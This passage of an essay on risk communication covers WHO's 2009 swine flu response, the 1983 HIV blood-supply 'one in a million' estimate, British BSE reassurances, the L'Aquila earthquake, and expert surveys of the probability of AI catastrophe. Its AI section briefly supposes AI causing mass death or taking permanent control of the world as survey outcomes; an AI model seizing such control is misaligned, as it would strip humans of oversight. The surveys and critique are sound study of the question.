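In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization that then had 47 member countries, adopted a report in which the British politician Paul Flynn accused WHO and national governments of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. The same month, Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in an investigation for the medical journal BMJ that experts who had helped write WHO's pandemic guidance had done paid work for companies that sold flu drugs and vaccines, and that WHO had not disclosed this in the guidance.

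Critics also accused WHO of removing severity from its definition of a pandemic just before it declared one. WHO denied this, as Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee examines undue influence coordination in WHO avian flu response* (2010) reported.

WHO had by then appointed a review committee, chaired by Fineberg. In its report, published in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), the committee found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions. It noted that WHO had delayed phase 6 until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions, which is hard to reconcile with a plot to activate vaccine contracts. It attributed WHO's caution to the public health ethos of preventing disease and saving lives. Mathews, Cooper and Stallones had shown much the same attitude in 1976.

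The committee found that WHO's official definition of a pandemic had always depended on spread alone. But a document on WHO's website had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", and WHO had changed it without notice or explanation. WHO had also kept secret the names of the members of the emergency committee that advised it on the pandemic phases. Five members and an adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest. WHO judged none serious enough to exclude anyone, and published the details only when it declared the pandemic over in August 2010.

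WHO appointed Fineberg's committee to judge WHO's own conduct, and a search of documents and interviews cannot rule out subtle influence. However, the committee had full access to WHO's internal files, heard testimony from Flynn and the BMJ's editor, and criticized WHO at length. The critics produced good evidence of undisclosed conflicts of interest, but no evidence that those conflicts had changed a decision.

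The committee also argued that the danger had looked serious when governments had to order vaccine. Among 899 patients in Mexican hospitals between late March and June 1, 2009, 58 became critically ill and 41 percent of those died. In August a panel advising the US president described a possible scenario in which 30,000 to 90,000 Americans would die. The midpoint of that range was about five times the later estimate of actual deaths.

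### Counting the dead

Recorded deaths also understate the pandemic's toll. Laboratories around the world confirmed about 18,500 deaths from the virus, but most people who die of flu are never tested. In 2012 Fatimah Dawood and colleagues estimated in The Lancet Infectious Diseases that the virus had killed about 284,500 people in its first year (range 151,700 to 575,400), about 15 times the confirmed count. A 2013 study by Lone Simonsen and colleagues, which covered only respiratory deaths in the last nine months of 2009, estimated 123,000 to 203,000.

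The victims were also unusually young. Fineberg's committee cites an estimate that 87 percent of the Americans who died were under 65, and that working-age adults were 12 times as likely to die as in a typical flu season. A pandemic can therefore take many more years of life than seasonal flu even if it kills no more people.

Undercounting does not make 65,000 a good forecast for Britain. It was probably much worse in poor countries, where fewer hospitals could test for the virus. But 457 deaths is a minimum count, so comparing it with a worst case of 65,000 does not show that officials overreacted.

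### What officials had learned from 1976

Fineberg thought policymakers had absorbed the main lesson of 1976, which was to separate preparing for a decision from making it. Britain's vaccination program supports his view because, unlike Ford's plan, it proceeded in stages. The government bought vaccine for everyone but began in October 2009 with health workers and people at high risk, then added children under five in November. Its vaccine advisers reviewed the evidence again in January and February 2010 and advised against extending the program to other healthy people, and ministers followed that advice.

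In early May, British ministers also set triggers for ending containment, the policy of tracing contacts and giving them antivirals to slow the spread. These included sustained spread in the community, good evidence that the virus was no worse than seasonal flu, and health services overwhelmed by cases. Containment still ran until July 2, longer than the people carrying it out had expected.

Other lessons were missing from the contracts and the plans. Staats had recommended scheduled reviews in 1977, but a review is of limited use to a buyer who cannot cancel the contract. British plans followed WHO's phases so closely that they did not fit the outbreak. Planners had expected the virus to reach Britain after WHO declared phase 6, but it arrived on the day WHO declared phase 4. Ministers then prepared for the worst case without deliberately choosing to. Hine's first recommendation was that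 they should decide early and consciously whether to do that or to prepare for the most likely outcome while watching for changes.

### Alert rules since 2009

When WHO declared the pandemic over, its director-general, Margaret Chan, acknowledged wide agreement that the phases needed review, especially how they account for severity, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO declares flu pandemic over experts behind response to be revealed* (2010). In 2013 WHO replaced the six phases with four broader ones, called interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. It also told countries to base their actions on their own risk assessments, not the global phase. In 2017 it introduced a separate method for assessing flu severity, as Fineberg's committee had recommended.

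These changes applied only to flu. When WHO called Covid-19 a pandemic on March 11, 2020, the word had no legal force. WHO had declared a "public health emergency of international concern", its highest formal alarm, six weeks earlier.

In 2024 WHO's member countries added a definition of "pandemic emergency" to the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs such alarms. It took effect on September 19, 2025, except in countries that rejected the changes, including the United States. To qualify, a disease must now not only spread widely but also threaten to overwhelm health systems and cause substantial social or economic disruption, and it must require a stronger international response. WHO can act before any of this harm occurs if the disease is "at high risk" of causing it, but the regulations do not specify how high the risk must be.

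## Official reassurance that failed: HIV in blood, mad cow disease and the L'Aquila earthquake

Officials can also do harm by telling people a danger is small. In 1983 American blood banks put the risk of getting AIDS from a transfusion at one in a million, but more than 12,000 recipients caught HIV. British ministers insisted for years that beef was safe, then announced in 1996 that it had probably given people a fatal brain disease. In 2009 an Italian official said on television that the people of L'Aquila were in no danger, and six days later an earthquake killed 309 people.

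### One in a million

In July 1982 CDC reported that three men with hemophilia, a clotting disorder, had infections typical of AIDS. People with hemophilia injected a clotting concentrate made from the pooled plasma of 1,000 to 20,000 or more donors. In December CDC reported a suspected AIDS case in a baby who had received transfusions from 19 donors, one of whom had since developed AIDS. AIDS was also spreading in the same pattern as hepatitis B, which passes through blood. According to the Institute of Medicine's *HIV and the Blood Supply* (1995), CDC had enough evidence by January 1983 to conclude that blood almost certainly transmitted AIDS, but nobody knew how often.

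CDC called a public meeting in Atlanta on January 4. No test for the AIDS virus existed yet, so Donald Francis of CDC's virology division proposed that blood banks question donors about their sexual behavior and test blood for a hepatitis B antibody that many AIDS patients carried. He also tried to get agreement on how many transfusion cases it would take for advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates blood, to support screening. The meeting ended without agreement on any of this.

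In June the three main blood banking organizations said the risk appeared to be "on the order of one case per million patients transfused". This roughly matched the number of known cases. By January 1984 CDC knew of 31 people with AIDS whose only risk factor was a transfusion between 1978 and 1983. About four million Americans received transfusions each year, so 31 cases in five years comes to between one and two per million. But AIDS usually takes years to develop, and most infected people still felt well, so they were not counted. This made transfusions look safer than they were, the opposite of what happened in Mexico in 2009, when uncounted mild cases made flu look deadlier than it was.

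Blood banks began testing for HIV in 1985 and found antibodies in 0.04 percent of donations. CDC's *Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infection in Transfusion Recipients and Their Family Members*, published in 1987, applied that rate to the 18 million units of blood and blood components that hospitals had transfused in 1984:

18,000,000 × 0.0004 = 7,200

If every infected unit transmitted the virus and went to a different patient, about one patient in 550 caught HIV that year. CDC assumed that 60 percent of those infected had since died of the illness for which they needed blood. Even counting only the infected patients who survived, the risk was about one in 1,400, or 700 times the blood banks' figure.

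The blood banks could not have known this in June 1983. But in March the Public Health Service, the parent agency of CDC and FDA, had reported that people might carry the disease for up to two years before falling ill, and that the people able to transmit it might far outnumber those with symptoms. Anyone who accepted that report should have treated the case count as a minimum. An accurate statement would have been "at least one in a million so far, and possibly many times more".

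The Institute of Medicine concluded that blood bank officials had chosen a rate low enough to justify their reluctance to do more, and had kept to it all year as the evidence accumulated. Motive is hard to prove, but the June statement did use the figure to support a policy. The sentence after the figure warned that letting patients choose their own donors would disrupt the blood supply.

### What the number did to the decision

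The hepatitis test cost $3 a unit, and patients received an average of about five units, so testing the blood for a million patients would have cost $15 million. By the blood banks' estimate, that would have prevented at most one case of AIDS. At the infection rate found in 1985, those five million units would have included 2,000 infected ones. A CDC study published that year found the hepatitis antibody in 62 percent of donors linked to transfusion cases. At that rate, the test would have caught about 1,240 of the infected units, at about $12,000 each. Replacing rejected donors would have added to the cost, but would not have brought it anywhere near the $15 million or more per case implied by the blood banks' estimate.

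Much of the 1983 argument was instead about the test's accuracy. CDC said the test would detect about 90 percent of donors with AIDS, while other studies suggested 25 to 40 percent. The Institute of Medicine could find no published data behind CDC's claim, so CDC was also asking people to trust a number without showing the evidence. But even at 25 percent, the test would have caught 500 infected units at a cost of $30,000 each. The number of infected donors mattered far more than the test's accuracy, and nobody produced a serious estimate of that number.

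The blood banks also resisted because they feared shortages and thought it offensive to ask volunteers about their sex lives. Some gay organizations objected that excluding gay men was discriminatory. The blood banks distrusted CDC as well. An American Red Cross memo from January 1983 said that CDC "increasingly needs a major epidemic to justify its existence". The Institute of Medicine thought that the swine flu program had weakened CDC's confidence in itself and made other health agencies more skeptical of its warnings. If so, the 1976 program did harm that does not appear in any of its accounts. The memo, however, mentioned budget cuts, not swine flu.

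There were also cheaper options. One plasma company began turning away high-risk donors in December 1982, and its competitors soon followed. New York's blood program let donors confidentially mark their blood for research only, and 1.4 percent of them did. The Institute of Medicine concluded that it would have been reasonable to require both direct questions and the hepatitis test in January 1983. It found that officials had consistently picked the least aggressive option they could justify. Officials underreacted, given what people knew at the time.

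Screening would have done much less for people with hemophilia. Farrugia (2025), in *Pathogen Safety Issues Around the “Blood Scandals” 1995–2024*, explains that excluding high-risk donors made ordinary transfusions much safer before any HIV test existed, but that a few infected donations were enough to contaminate a whole pool of plasma. If 0.04 percent of donations are infected, a pool of 10,000 contains four infected ones on average, and removing three of them still leaves the pool infectious. Heating the concentrate made from the plasma could kill the virus, but manufacturers introduced heat treatment only in 1983 and 1984. More than half of the 16,000 Americans with hemophilia caught HIV.

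Stoto (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle and Emerging Biological Risks*, compared these decisions with the swine flu program and concluded that health officials tend to take full action or none, when they could take intermediate steps and adjust them as evidence comes in. This is slightly unfair to the blood banks, which did hand out leaflets and expand medical checks. The Institute of Medicine recommended a set of triggers for action, with each response proportionate to the size of the risk and the quality of the evidence. Under its scheme, blood banks would adopt a partly effective test right away if the test carried little risk, while weaker evidence might lead only to a study.

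False alarms on the scale of 1976 may be fairly rare. The European Environment Agency reviewed 88 cases in which critics had accused governments of regulating needlessly, and found that only four, including swine flu, were false alarms. The review does not show how often precautions are excessive, because the agency set aside undecided cases and judged precautions by how things turned out.

### "Remote", and extremely serious if wrong

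The British government started with a much better risk assessment than the blood banks had. Its vets had identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. In 1988 ministers asked a small group of scientists led by the zoologist Richard Southwood to advise on it. The group reasoned largely from scrapie, a similar disease that sheep had carried for more than two centuries without any sign that people could catch it. In February 1989 the group called the risk to humans remote, but warned that if they were wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious".

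A decision-maker needed both halves of that judgment. Suppose "remote" meant a 1 percent chance that people could catch BSE from beef, and that the disease would then kill one in every thousand of Britain's 57 million people. The expected toll would be 1 percent of 57,000, or 570 deaths. That would justify substantial spending on precautions, but a minister who remembered only the word "remote" might see no reason to spend anything.

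On the day the report was published, the government told the House of Lords that the risk "appears remote", according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament. Hansard also shows that ministers had acted before the report came out. In July 1988 they had banned feeding the remains of cattle and sheep to other cattle and sheep, the probable source of the disease. In November 1989 they banned brain, spinal cord and some other offal from human food, although Southwood's group had asked for this only in baby food.

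Officials' public statements became less and less cautious. In May 1990 vets reported that a cat had died of a similar disease, which suggested that BSE could pass to other species. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, responded by offering his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of the cameras, and the chief medical officer, Donald Acheson, said that everyone could eat beef safely. Acheson's statement depended on slaughterhouses removing the banned offal, a condition that few people would have noticed. His successor repeated the assurance in 1993. In December 1995 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, said on television that there was "no conceivable risk" from eating beef.

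On March 20, 1996, Dorrell told Parliament that ten young people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE. The European Union banned British beef exports within a week. The new disease eventually killed 178 people in Britain. The government had millions of older cattle slaughtered, and officials later projected that the crisis would cost taxpayers £3.7 billion by 2002.

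A public inquiry led by the judge Nicholas Phillips reported in October 2000. The Independent quoted its finding that the "vast majority" of those handling BSE had sincerely believed it was no threat to people. The inquiry concluded that the government had not lied, but was wrong to run a campaign of reassurance, which it did because it was preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. For years officials had cited Southwood's report as if it settled the question, and had lost sight of its warning. In a debate on the findings, recorded in Hansard (2001), one speaker said that officials had not recognized that any other view might be valid.

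The reassurance also undermined the precautions. Slaughterhouse workers and inspectors had heard for years that beef was safe, which gave them little reason to be strict about a messy and tedious job. In 1995 government vets found pieces of spinal cord attached to carcasses that slaughterhouses had passed as fit to eat. The offal ban probably prevented many infections, and ministers deserve credit for imposing it before they had proof. They underreacted mainly by enforcing it loosely and by telling the public that beef was safe.

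### Six days in L'Aquila

Small tremors shook L'Aquila, a medieval city of about 70,000 people in central Italy, throughout the first months of 2009. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician who measured radon gas seeping from the ground, was alarming people with earthquake predictions. At the end of March he reportedly warned of an earthquake in Sulmona, a town about 50 kilometers away, that never came.

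On March 30 a tremor of about magnitude 4 hit L'Aquila, the strongest so far. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, sent the government's expert panel on major risks to meet there the next day. In a phone call that police happened to be recording, he described the meeting as a media operation to reassure the public.

In a television interview shortly before the meeting, Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said scientists had told him there was no danger because the tremors were steadily releasing energy. When the interviewer asked whether people should have a glass of wine in the meantime, De Bernardinis agreed and recommended a Montepulciano.

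The claim about energy was wrong. About a thousand magnitude 4 tremors release as much energy as one magnitude 6 earthquake, and a cluster of small tremors makes a large earthquake somewhat more likely. According to the minutes of the meeting, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said that an earthquake like the one that destroyed the city in 1703 was unlikely in the short term, but that nobody could rule it out absolutely.

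The earthquake struck at 3:32 a.m. on April 6. Many families in L'Aquila traditionally left the house after a tremor and spent the night outdoors. Relatives of the dead later testified that two tremors had shaken the city in the hours before the earthquake, and that some people had stayed in bed because of what officials had said.

In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Scientists around the world protested that Italy was punishing seismologists for failing to predict an earthquake, although the prosecution's case was about poor risk assessment and false reassurance. An appeals court acquitted the six experts in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both rulings in 2015.

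Boschi's judgment had two parts, and television viewers heard only a distorted version of the first. The other two reassurances lost their conditions in a similar way. Southwood's group thought the human risk remote unless BSE behaved differently from scrapie, and "one in a million" held only if AIDS appeared soon after infection. In 1976, by the time the advisers' warning reached the budget director, a possible pandemic had become a certain one. Warnings and reassurances both easily lose their conditions when people repeat them. What people keep depends partly on what they want to achieve, such as getting a program approved or keeping the public calm.

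### A hundred times a very small chance

De Bernardinis could not simply have said the opposite, because a large earthquake was still very unlikely on any given day. Take a town that suffers a destructive earthquake about once in 200 years, or once in 73,000 days. On an ordinary day the chance is about 0.0014 percent. If a series of tremors makes an earthquake a hundred times as likely, the chance rises to

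100 × 1/73,000 = 1/730

or about 0.14 percent a day. Even a 500-fold increase brings it to only 0.7 percent. Both "the danger is a hundred times greater than usual" and "there is a 99.86 percent chance that nothing will happen today" are then true, and an official can frighten or soothe people by choosing between them.

If the chance stayed at 0.14 percent a day, it would add up to about 1 percent over a week and 4 percent over a month, but the daily chance usually falls as the tremors die down.

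After the disaster, Bertolaso appointed an international commission of earthquake scientists to advise on forecasting. Its final report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), distinguished a prediction, which states that an earthquake will or will not happen in a given place and period, from a forecast, which gives a probability. The commission found no reliable method of short-term prediction. Forecasts could show the daily chance of a large earthquake rising a hundredfold or more, but that chance typically stayed below 1 percent.

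Evacuating a city at such odds would do a lot of harm. At a daily probability of 0.14 percent, officials would keep people out of their homes for an average of 730 days for every earthquake. Patients would have to leave hospitals, businesses would close, and after a few false alarms many people would refuse to go. If Sulmona had been evacuated on Giuliani's warning, its people would have left needlessly.

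The break-even formula gives a rough idea of when evacuation makes sense. Suppose evacuating 70,000 people costs €100 per person per day and would save 300 lives in an earthquake, and the government values each life saved at €2 million. Evacuation then costs €7 million a day and saves lives valued at €600 million if an earthquake strikes, so it is worthwhile only if the daily chance of an earthquake is above about 1.2 percent. That is more than eight times the chance in the example.

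Other precautions are much cheaper. If 5,000 people in the weakest old buildings slept in tents or cars at a cost of €10 each per night, and this saved 75 lives in an earthquake, the cost would be €50,000 a night and the benefit €150 million. The break-even chance would be about 0.03 percent, well below 0.14 percent. Peresan (2012) likewise argued in *Operational earthquake forecast/prediction* that a forecast's value depends on the whole range of possible responses, from better preparedness to evacuation. A forecast far too weak to justify evacuating a city can still justify checking emergency supplies or staying with relatives in a sturdier house.

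Jordan and colleagues advised the Italian government to give the public regular, authoritative information about short-term earthquake probabilities, in quiet periods as well as in a crisis. They also wanted officials to compare costs and benefits and set probability thresholds for each alert level in advance. Several countries now officially use this kind of forecasting. The seismologist Leila Mizrahi explains that an authorized body uses current activity to calculate the chance of earthquakes in a given area and period, then shares it with civil protection agencies, other authorities or the public.

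Based on the figures above, an official in L'Aquila could have said that a destructive earthquake was much more likely than usual but still had only about a 1 percent chance of happening that week, and that people in old stone houses might prefer to sleep elsewhere. This statement would have been consistent with the local custom of spending the night outdoors after a tremor.

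## What AI experts estimate, and how far the numbers can be trusted

Hundreds of experts have estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check their estimates against, as seismologists have with thousands of earthquakes. In the main surveys, the typical answer ranges from a fraction of 1 percent to 10 percent, depending on what the question counts as a catastrophe, what period it covers and who answers.

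### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and tests predictions, runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its experts are computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy researchers. The survey also includes members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

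In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that, within five years, AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of the world's population, or over 800 million people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median estimates for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The estimates that assume neither scenario come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

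| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08 percent | 1 percent | 2 percent |
| No condition | 0.3 percent | 2 percent | 5 percent |
| Rapid | 1 percent | 5 percent | 10 percent |

The forecasters wrote that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. Some doubted that a disaster would reach this size, because they expected smaller ones to push governments to require safeguards first.

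The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that a smaller AI-driven disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, would happen before the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70 percent and the public 35 percent. The warning "AI could cause a disaster by 2050" could therefore refer to this event or to one that experts gave a 2 percent chance.

### Different questions, different answers

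The most widely quoted figure comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. It asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered that question, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that 38 to 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

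Both LEAP and the 2023 survey have a median of 5 percent, but their questions covered different outcomes. Only the 2023 survey would count AI taking permanent control of the world without killing anyone, and only LEAP would count AI killing a billion people if the rest recovered. LEAP's question also covers only the period to 2100, while the 2023 question had no time limit. Another version of the 2023 question set a limit of 100 years, and the mean answer was 14.4 percent, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

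Experts give much higher estimates when catastrophe is defined more loosely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel 2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks in late 2025, using the Delphi method that Schoenbaum had applied to swine flu. For 18 of the 24, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10 percent if nobody added new safeguards. LEAP's experts, using a stricter definition, put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3 percent. In the Delphi study, either $100 billion of damage or a collapse of privacy was enough to count as catastrophic, as MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains.

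Estimates depend even on the format of the answer. In a survey the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered with a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when the question asked for odds of "1 in X". Many people evidently have no settled number in mind, and 5 percent may simply be how they express "small" on a scale from 0 to 100. Pollsters can also make mistakes over a question's wording. The institute had to revise its first LEAP report because it had presented the results of one question as ordinary probabilities, when the question had asked panelists to predict how other panelists would answer. The discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* records the correction.

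People who volunteer a personal estimate, often called a "p(doom)", rarely define it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three from AI researchers. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than 10 percent for human extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50 percent with no stated time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Nobody can rank or average these estimates, because they differ in their time limits and conditions.

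### Who gets asked, and who replies

Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a version of the 2023 question. Their average answer was 50.5 percent, three times the researchers' average. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried about AI than most.

The same problem affects the 2023 survey to an unknown degree. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly 14 percent took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Half of those who answered put the risk at 5 percent or more. If everyone who didn't respond thought the risk negligible, only about 7 percent of the researchers invited would put it that high. That assumption is extreme, but the survey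 results don't rule it out.

AI researchers appear less worried about extinction when surveys ask open-ended questions. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and concluded in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that for most it was not an existential threat. This is compatible with the 2023 figures, since somebody can think extinction 5 percent likely and still worry more about a harm that is already happening. In a survey described by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half the researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, but they could hold that view whether they put the risk of extinction at 1 percent or 50 percent.

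*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gave the 2023 question to 241 AI models. The median answer was 10 percent, and nine in ten answers were between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models agreed much more closely than humans do, but this is weak evidence because they learned from much the same text, including the published surveys. Their 241 answers may amount to only a few independent opinions.

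### Why months of argument changed few minds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to see whether people who disagreed about such risks could persuade one another. From June to October, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters exchanged forecasts and written arguments, and could win money for changing other people's minds. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor quote the results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent, and three-quarters of them gave 1 percent or less. The institute reported that few participants had changed their minds, even among the most active.

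Part of the gap existed from the start because of who had signed up. About 42 percent of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, against 9 percent of the superforecasters. The gap more likely survived months of discussion because participants had arguments to offer each other but hardly any new facts. Their written reasons contained stories about what powerful AI might do but no quantitative models of the outcomes, and readers can disagree about how plausible such stories are.

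The institute then brought together 22 people from the two ends of the debate. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent. Together they looked for events before 2030 that would most change their minds, but one of the best they found was expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point. Their estimates were much closer for a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, at 30 percent for the skeptics and 40 percent for the concerned group. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how fast AI would change the world. People judge that partly by their general sense of how quickly the world changes, which a few months of debate won't shift.

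### What has happened since

Forecasts about the speed of AI progress can be checked, and both groups' forecasts were too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts on 38 of the tournament's questions with what happened. Four of the questions were about AI progress. Three covered scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth covered a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025.

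| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |

Later forecasts have fared little better. In spring 2026, the median forecast among LEAP's experts was that by the end of the year AI would be able to finish software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80 percent success. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the same institute, reports that on May 8, before the survey closed, the testing organization METR put one model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the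 Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026, fourteen years before the deadline, although this doesn't make the 60 percent forecast a mistake.

The superforecasters were further off about AI progress, but the tournament doesn't support the conclusion that they also underestimate the danger. The comparison on AI progress rests on only four questions. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering within their own fields, and individuals' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. Someone who correctly predicts how capable AI will be may also still misjudge whether it will be safe.

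The errors do matter in another way. LEAP's experts think a catastrophe is five times as likely by 2100 if progress is rapid. Suppose, as a simplification, that only the slow and rapid worlds are possible and that one person holds all the median views. That person's 5 percent overall implies a 37.5 percent chance of the rapid world, since

0.375 × 10 + 0.625 × 2 = 5

If events raised the chance of the rapid-progress scenario to 75 percent, the overall risk would rise to 8 percent, even if no one had learned anything new about how dangerous powerful AI is. Someone who thinks the panel is still underestimating progress has reason to give more weight to the bottom row of its table.

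### The case against using the numbers

The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, makes fun of the habit of coping with a complicated question by making up a number. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued against this habit. They say that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could accept, so if the reason is a probability, somebody has to be able to justify it to a skeptic. They see only three ways to do that, and they think all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

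One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases, called a reference class, as a car insurer does with past accidents. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. They are right that these cases can't supply a probability, though, as they admit, uniqueness is a matter of degree. The advisers in 1976 had only three well-observed pandemics to go on, which was poor evidence but better than none.

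Another way is to calculate the risk from a tested theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids even though none has ever wiped out humanity, because they have observed thousands of small impacts, know how much rarer larger ones are, and can estimate how big an impact would have to be to ruin harvests worldwide. The unknowns for AI are future inventions and how people will govern them. No theory of these has passed comparable tests, so this premise holds too.

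The last way is to trust forecasters with a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1 percent and so exaggerates every rare danger. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. The two forecasters differ only on the rarest hundredth of events, and only slightly there, so luck on all the other questions outweighs the difference.

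Those figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different sets of questions. If both answer the same ones, their scores differ only on the rare events, and about a thousand questions about rare events are enough to tell them apart. Large exaggerations take even fewer questions to detect. Suppose someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated dangers, and none of them happens. If 1 percent were right, the chance of that would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. So it is possible to identify people who habitually exaggerate rare risks. The premise still holds for extinction, but for a simpler reason than the arithmetic suggests. Nobody has 300 separate AI extinctions to forecast, and a good record on floods or coups may not carry over.

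Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That is a reason to ask supporters of restrictions for stronger evidence, but it doesn't show that the estimates are too high. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, which could make their estimates too low.

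### Replies

One reader commented below the essay that uncertainty also weakens the case against restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about what would increase it. This is a fair objection to their policy advice, but it doesn't refute their criticism of the numbers.

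A related reply is that a decision still depends on a probability even if officials refuse to state one. If a safeguard costs $1 billion and would avert a tenth of the loss in a $1 trillion disaster, it breaks even when the chance of disaster is 1 percent. A government that rejects it because of its cost is acting as if the chance were lower, and nobody can challenge that estimate if it is never stated. Cooper's "unknown" in 1976 also left the probability unstated, but in support of acting. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that free societies should need more than a break-even case before they restrict people. That principle is reasonable, but officials would still have to judge whether the risk exceeds the higher threshold.

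Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that numerical forecasts let everyone see who is consistently right about AI progress. She is right about progress, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasting it. Her reply is weak so far on extinction, because forecasters' accuracy in the tournament did not predict their views on risk. The same finding counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that if anyone's estimates deserve weight, the superforecasters' do.

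A researcher quoted in the AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter replies more practically that a p(doom) matters only for particular decisions, so the first step is to work out what probability would change each one. For the middle half of the tournament's AI experts, a safeguard that breaks even at a probability of 0.1 percent is always worth adopting and one that breaks even at 20 percent never is, so their disagreement matters only for measures in between. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves similarly advise choosing policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

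Critics of these estimates have the strongest case when somebody multiplies a shaky probability by an enormous loss. If the loss is billions of lives, raising the probability from 0.01 to 1 percent makes a hundred times as much spending look justified, and no survey is precise enough to distinguish those two figures. People also misunderstand numbers, as they do words. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent.

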